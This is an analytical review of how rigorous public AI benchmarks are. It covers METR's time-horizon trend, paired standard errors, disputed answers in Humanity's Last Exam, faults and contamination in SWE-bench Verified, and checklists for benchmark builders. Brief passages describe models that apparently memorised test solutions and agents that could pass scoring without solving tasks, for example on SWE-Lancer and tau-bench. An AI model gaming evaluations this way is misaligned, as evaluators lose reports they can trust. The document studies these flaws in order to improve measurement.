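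METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgement, which partly answers the complaint that it tested only tasks a program can mark. Models did much worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

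METR's original graph showed a doubling every seven months, but Newsroom America and Faisal both report it as every four. Four months is closer to the later estimate for models since 2023, so a reader who compares it with the new 3.6 months would miss most of the reported acceleration.

### Which claims survived, and who corrected them

| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Horizons on METR's software tasks have grown exponentially since 2019 | Survived every reanalysis so far |
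| They double about every seven months | Holds for 2019 to 2025 as a whole; the recent pace looks faster, but its size depends on poorly measured long tasks |
| A given model has a horizon of a certain number of hours | Holds only to within a factor of two or so, and less for the strongest models |
| The hours are those that "humans" need | Failed; they are the hours of skilled contractors new to the code |
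| The trend shows when AI will do a month's work | Unproven; several growth curves fit, and most real projects are messier than the tasks |

Witkin's verdict that the graph tells us almost nothing is therefore too harsh. His criticism of the individual numbers was largely right.

Peer review seems to have contributed little to these corrections. The changes to the tasks, the regularization fix and the tests of the human times all came after NeurIPS accepted the paper. METR's staff made most of the numerical corrections. Because the data were open, Nguyen and Fithian, Moss, and ErnestScribbler could test the trend without METR's permission. Witkin drew attention to the maintainers' speed, which had been reported in an appendix, and identified an omission in the intervals that someone else later measured, though he calculated little that was new himself.

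METR fixed the regularization mistake almost a year after the preprint. The effect of errors in the human times became clear only after 20 months, when the graph had already shaped forecasts and politics. Criticism came long before measurement, so readers in early 2026 had to choose between Witkin and Kwa with little evidence about how large the problem was.

METR could help settle the remaining dispute by releasing anonymized records of who attempted each task. It could also pay a fixed fee to a second group of engineers, recruited from outside its network, to repeat a few dozen tasks of varying lengths. If the new times differed from the old ones by the same factor at every task length, the doubling time would stay the same and only the time labels on the graph would change. If the factor grew with task length, METR would have to revise the doubling time as well.

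## How much rigour a public benchmark needs

Benchmark builders have to decide how many questions to write, how carefully to check the answers and how many times to run each model. Extra checks take time and money, and companies may release several new models before a thorough audit is finished. But with too few checks, noise and wrong answer keys can be mistaken for progress. The precision needed also depends on whether people use the benchmark to follow a trend, rank models, choose a product or decide whether a model is safe to release.

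### A four-point lead on 500 questions

Suppose model A answers 74% of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 70%. A may be better, or this set of questions may have suited it. The standard error measures how far a model's score typically falls from the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a score p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.96 percentage points for A and 2.05 for B.

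If each model had answered a separate set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.96² + 2.05²), or 2.84 points. A's lead would be only 1.4 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in six, so the lead would be weak evidence that A is better.

But both models answered the same 500 questions, which allows a much sharper comparison.

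| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 335 (67%) | 35 (7%) |
| A wrong | 15 (3%) | 115 (23%) |

The 450 questions on which the models did equally well give no evidence about which is better. Of the other 50, only A was right on 35 and only B on 15. Equally good models would split them that unevenly less than one time in 100. If each question counts as +1 when only A was right, −1 when only B was right, and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.07 + 0.03 − 0.04² = 0.0984, so the standard error is √(0.0984/500), or 1.4 points. The same four-point lead is now about 2.9 standard errors. Testing the models on separate sets of questions would take about 2,000 questions each to give the same certainty.

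The gain depends on how similar the two models are. If A alone had been right on 12% of the questions and B alone on 8%, the lead would still be four points but only 2.0 standard errors.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought this method, long familiar in other sciences, to language model evaluations. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calls the improvement "free" because the evaluator already has the data. Readers usually can't make the comparison themselves, since it requires the result for every question and most announcements give only averages. Miller suggests publishing one more number, the correlation between the two models' question-by-question scores, so that anyone can calculate the smaller standard error.

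### How many questions are enough

Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show the danger of taking a table of scores at face value. Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three tests.

| Benchmark | Size | Galleon's lead in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 problems | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 problems | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
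| MGSM | 250 problems, each in ten languages | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Only Galleon's win on MATH is clearly more than chance. HumanEval is too small to confirm a three-point difference. MGSM's 2,500 questions provide less information than 2,500 unrelated ones would, because a model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail it in Swahili too.

Ignoring groups of related questions can make a result look much more precise than it is. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Using real results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, which treats the questions as unrelated. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

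Miller also gives a formula for calculating how many questions a benchmark needs. Under his assumptions, it takes about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, so he advises builders to write at least 1,000. Smaller differences require many more. If two models disagree on a tenth of the questions, as A and B did, confirming a one-point lead takes nearly 8,000.

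Running each question several times helps when a model's answers vary. In one of Miller's examples, four runs per question halve the variance of the score. Doubling the number of questions would do the same with half the computing, but someone would have to write them. He calculates that for a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, going from one run per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. More runs can't make up for having so few questions. He also warns against lowering the temperature to make scores look steadier, because this changes the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure.

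### Why error bars say nothing about validity

Miller's formulas treat the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary collection. An error bar shows how much the score might change with another sample from it. If the whole collection has a fault, for example because the longest answer is usually correct or the model has seen the source material, another sample will have it too. Adding questions then narrows the error bar without correcting the score.

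Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions in more than a hundred subjects. *Nature* published its description, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors. The paper gives GPT-5's score as 25.3%, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. It also estimates that experts disagree with the official answer to 15.4% of the questions. This disagreement is a much larger problem than the margin of error, which does not include it.

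### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The exam's makers offered $500,000 in prizes for questions that leading models could not answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed on about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. The reviewers had graduate degrees, but the makers did not expect them to verify each solution in full. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

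The filter concentrated errors. When the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question passes the filter. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer. Almost all of these 2,100 would pass the filter and make up 16% of the 13,000 that passed. This is only an illustration, since many attempts were probably revisions of the same question, but it shows how a low error rate among submissions can become a high one in the finished test.

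After releasing Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, its makers paid the public to report errors. The paper says that this programme ended on 21 March 2025 and that they removed every correctly reported error. They also removed questions that a model could easily answer with a web search.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its own agent and outside experts to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

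The benchmark's makers ran their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions and put the disagreement rate at 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. They argue that several reviewers are necessary because one may know a decades-old paper the others missed. They also say that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory work and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

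The argument for several reviewers is sound and explains part of the gap between the two audits. The other two defences are weaker. If an answer rests on unpublished experience, nobody else can check it, and a model that gives a defensible alternative is still marked wrong. Whichever figure is right, the public search for errors missed a large number of disputed answers.

"Humanity's Last Exam" now has several versions, so a score on it means little unless the version is given. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes HLE-Rolling, a copy whose makers keep correcting it and have replaced some easy questions with harder ones. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines many benchmarks into an index, replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in October 2026.

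### Code that passes and code that people would accept

Software benchmarks use automated tests instead of an answer key, and these tests can reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones. OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software developers screen its 500 problems. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved reliably. At least 59.4% of these had serious faults, such as tests that reject working solutions because they differ from the original programmer's. OpenAI also found signs that leading models had been trained on the problems or their solutions, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

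About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were therefore faulty, and OpenAI had not audited 362 of the rest. The faults matter most for the best models. A model that solves 80% of the problems fails 100 of them, and many of those may be faulty. If another model scores three points higher, it may have written better code, or it may have remembered the original solutions and so passed tests that no honest attempt would pass.

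METR looked at the opposite error. It asked maintainers of the software in SWE-bench to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, because the fixes broke the project's conventions, damaged other code or did not really solve the problem. At that rate, a model that scores 60% would write a fix that maintainers accept at the first attempt for only about 30% of the problems. The models might do better if they could respond to comments, as human programmers do. FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark from the company Cognition, now grades each change by whether a maintainer would accept it.

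Zhu and colleagues found similar faults in other tests of AI agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025):

- τ-bench counted some empty responses as successes. This and similar weaknesses overstated performance by 38%.
- SWE-Lancer did not keep its answers fully out of reach, so an agent could score 100% without solving anything.
- KernelBench tested programs on too narrow a range of inputs and overstated the share of correct ones by about 31%.
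- OSWorld relied on websites that had since changed, and understated performance in one part by 28%.

None of these faults would show up in a confidence interval, but most are easy to find by trying to cheat the scoring program or by submitting an agent that does nothing.

### What the checklists demand

Four sets of guidance are meant to prevent such problems. Two are mainly for people who build benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from the faults they found, and Reuel and colleagues, some of whom later worked on *Evaluation Cards*, published BetterBench in 2024. The other two, NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2 and the document that AAIMES Network issued in July 2026, are for people who run benchmarks.

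| Guidance | Main demands | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| BetterBench | 46 good practices, from the design of a benchmark to its retirement | Documentation, and years of maintenance |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Tasks that require the ability in question, scoring that accepts only real successes, and open reporting of known flaws | Expert time to attack the tasks and the scoring |
| NIST AI 800-2 | A stated objective, and a procedure that is comparable across models, realistic and affordable | Planning, and adapting the test to its purpose |
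| AAIMES Network | Separate questions for tuning, repeated runs, human checks of AI judges, and complete logs | Computing, storage and staff time |

AAIMES Network builds on NIST's draft and adds more detail for outside evaluators. For example, it distinguishes how a model produces answers from how the evaluator scores them. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do. It also recommends that evaluators inspect the questions by hand, calculate in advance how many they need, and start with small runs to catch bugs before spending much on computing.

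Some of these demands conflict. If an evaluator tunes on most of a 500-question benchmark and holds back 20–30% for the final score, as AAIMES Network recommends, roughly 125 questions are left for that score. With a quarter of the questions, the standard error doubles, so A's lead over B would fall from 2.9 standard errors to 1.4, the same as before the paired comparison. AAIMES Network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each set matters more. An evaluator with 500 questions could tune on 100 and keep 400 for the final score.

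AAIMES Network also acknowledges that outside evaluators often have little money. It leaves a serious gap, however, because it doesn't say whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice or which steps on its list evaluators should put first if they can't afford them all.

There is little evidence that checklists change what people do. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a benchmark about exploiting software flaws, it reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%. But they wrote the checklist themselves, so this result does not show whether others will use it as well. BetterBench reviewed 24 benchmarks and found that most did not report statistical significance, but the review was not designed to show whether its checklist improves later work. Conference checklists had little measurable effect on disclosure, as the history of NeurIPS showed.

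Authors may also be able to satisfy a checklist easily without solving the problem. The conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) tells authors to explain which sources of variation their error bars capture and how they calculated them. An author could do both correctly for a test with a faulty answer key.

Software that computes the statistics by default seems a better option for improving them. Miller notes that Inspect, a widely used program for running evaluations, has a built-in function for the standard error, and that Chatbot Arena made confidence intervals popular by showing them with its rankings. Outside audits have a better record with faulty questions. FutureHouse's audit of Humanity's Last Exam led its makers to publish a recount and promise a version that they would keep correcting.

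### The benchmark builder's dilemma

Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, reviewed the benchmarking industry in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (October 2026). He argues that developers know how to raise a score, although doing so is expensive, but have a much less clear method for creating a meaningful benchmark at the frontier. He also thinks the difficulty of independent evaluation is underappreciated.

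Artificial Analysis's changes to its index show the problem. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable while companies released major models. The best models then improved so quickly that Artificial Analysis issued an interim version. It dropped GPQA-Diamond, which it still called exceptional, because the best models' scores were now too high to differ much. It also gave more weight to tests with private questions, to prevent developers from gaming the index. Less than two months later, it replaced the index again with a version based 60% on private questions or answers.

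Improving a benchmark can make new scores hard to compare with old ones. When the October version came out, the best model's lead over the top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12. Open-weight models are ones that people can download and run, though the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro had not yet released its weights. Progress alone could hardly quadruple the gap so quickly, so most of the change probably came from the new tests. Artificial Analysis launched a separate index at the same time to track progress on one continuous scale, which is a sensible way to keep scores comparable over time while updating the main tests to stay relevant.

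Harder tests also tend to be smaller, because good questions are expensive. The October index includes 40 physics problems that count for 10% of the total and 70 scientific computing tasks that count for 15%. If a model solves about half of each set in a single run, the choice of questions in these two sets alone gives its index score a standard error of about 1.2 points. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. Repeated runs and a paired comparison would reduce the error somewhat, but a one-point lead is not a good reason to choose one model over the other.

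Builders can reasonably reply that a test may stop being useful before a thorough audit is finished. *Humanity's Last Exam* was submitted to *Nature* in May 2025 and published in January 2026. The best model tested for the original release scored 8.5%, but the published paper already included one that scored 25.3%. Still, an audit has to be done only once to benefit every later use of the test, and builders can do most of it before the next model exists. The need for speed is a better reason to run a new model only once on release day than to never check the answers.

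### A standard for each use

People who want to follow a trend need a benchmark that keeps the same questions and procedure for years, with tasks that range from easy to very hard. They can tolerate some wrong answers in the key, because these lower every model's score in a similar way. The errors become a problem when the best models approach the highest score the key allows. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, progress will seem to stop at around 85%, even if the models are still improving.

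A benchmark can also rank models correctly when a fair number of its questions are faulty. Suppose that model A answers 80% of sound questions correctly and model B 70%, and that neither ever matches a wrong official answer. Their scores will differ by 8.5 points on a test with 2,500 questions, 15% of them faulty, and by 10 points on a cleaned version with 1,000 questions. But if the two scores are treated as separate samples, the gap is 6.3 standard errors on the large test and 5.2 on the clean one, so the flawed test is slightly better at ranking these two models, although both of its scores are too low. This is consistent with the finding that image classifiers kept their ranking on a new and harder test.

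The calculation fails if one developer has had better access to the test. A model that has memorised wrong answers from the answer key would score higher on the faulty questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that two companies had each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena, in addition to the advantages of private testing. A fair ranking also needs the same scaffold for every model. Epoch AI considers the choice of scaffold the largest single influence on SWE-bench Verified scores. A lead within two standard errors should be reported as a tie.

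Either kind of precision is less useful to a buyer. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline scores differed only slightly. Lambert says in *Lecture 12* that these gaps didn't show which model to use, and that people found the real differences in ease of use and behaviour on long tasks.

Average scores also conceal how reliable a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks come in groups of four close variants. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all scored at least 98.5% when one success in four was enough, but their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% when they had to succeed every time.

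The top five of the 18 models answered 96–98% of single questions correctly but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Much of that drop is to be expected, because four independent attempts with a 97% chance of success will all succeed only 89% of the time. The stricter measure still matters to businesses because many jobs consist of several steps that must all go right. The researchers work for Google and included its models in the test, so a replication by an outside group would be useful.

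A business choosing a model is better off testing two or three candidates on a few hundred of its own tasks, running each task several times, and comparing the results task by task. Such a test would be too small and too specific to that business to publish as a benchmark, but it measures what the business wants to know.

Release decisions need the strictest standard, because a test for dangerous abilities has to measure a model's actual level of ability, and errors that hardly matter for a ranking can change the decision. Suppose a company treats 40% on a virology test as its danger threshold, and its model could answer 46% of sound questions. If 15% of the official answers are wrong and the model never matches them, it will score about 39% and appear safe. Several experts should check each answer in such a test, and its error rate should be known. The company should compare the upper end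 of the confidence interval with the threshold, and should have no part in choosing which runs count.

The cost is modest compared with the stakes. Having three experts each spend an hour on every question in a 500-question benchmark, at $100 an hour, would cost $150,000, less than a third of the prize money for Humanity's Last Exam. That would be hard to justify for a student's benchmark that nobody will use to make a decision. An author with little money could have experts check a random sample of 200 questions. If they found 15% faulty, the true rate would probably lie between 10% and 20%, which is precise enough to warn readers.

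### What would settle it

Researchers could start by collecting the question-by-question answers behind a few hundred published claims that one model beats another. They would repeat each comparison with paired standard errors, first on all the questions and then without those that experts consider faulty. If most of the claims still held, loose standards would have done little harm to rankings. If many did not, the researchers could see whether noise or faulty questions accounted for more of the failures, and benchmark builders would know where to spend their money.

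A conference or funder could test the checklists by randomly assigning teams that are building benchmarks to one of three groups: no extra help, a checklist, or a checklist and a paid outside auditor. Experts who didn't know which group each team was in would count the faulty questions and the ways to cheat the scoring, and the teams would record their costs and delays. If the checklist alone removed most of the faults, every conference should require one. If only the auditor made a difference, funders should pay for audits of the benchmarks that people rely on most.

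Neither study would show whether rigorous benchmarks lead to better decisions. To test this, researchers would have to compare scores with later results, such as the share of a model's code that maintainers accept over six months. If carefully audited benchmarks predicted these results no better than unaudited ones, buyers would have little reason to wait for an audit.
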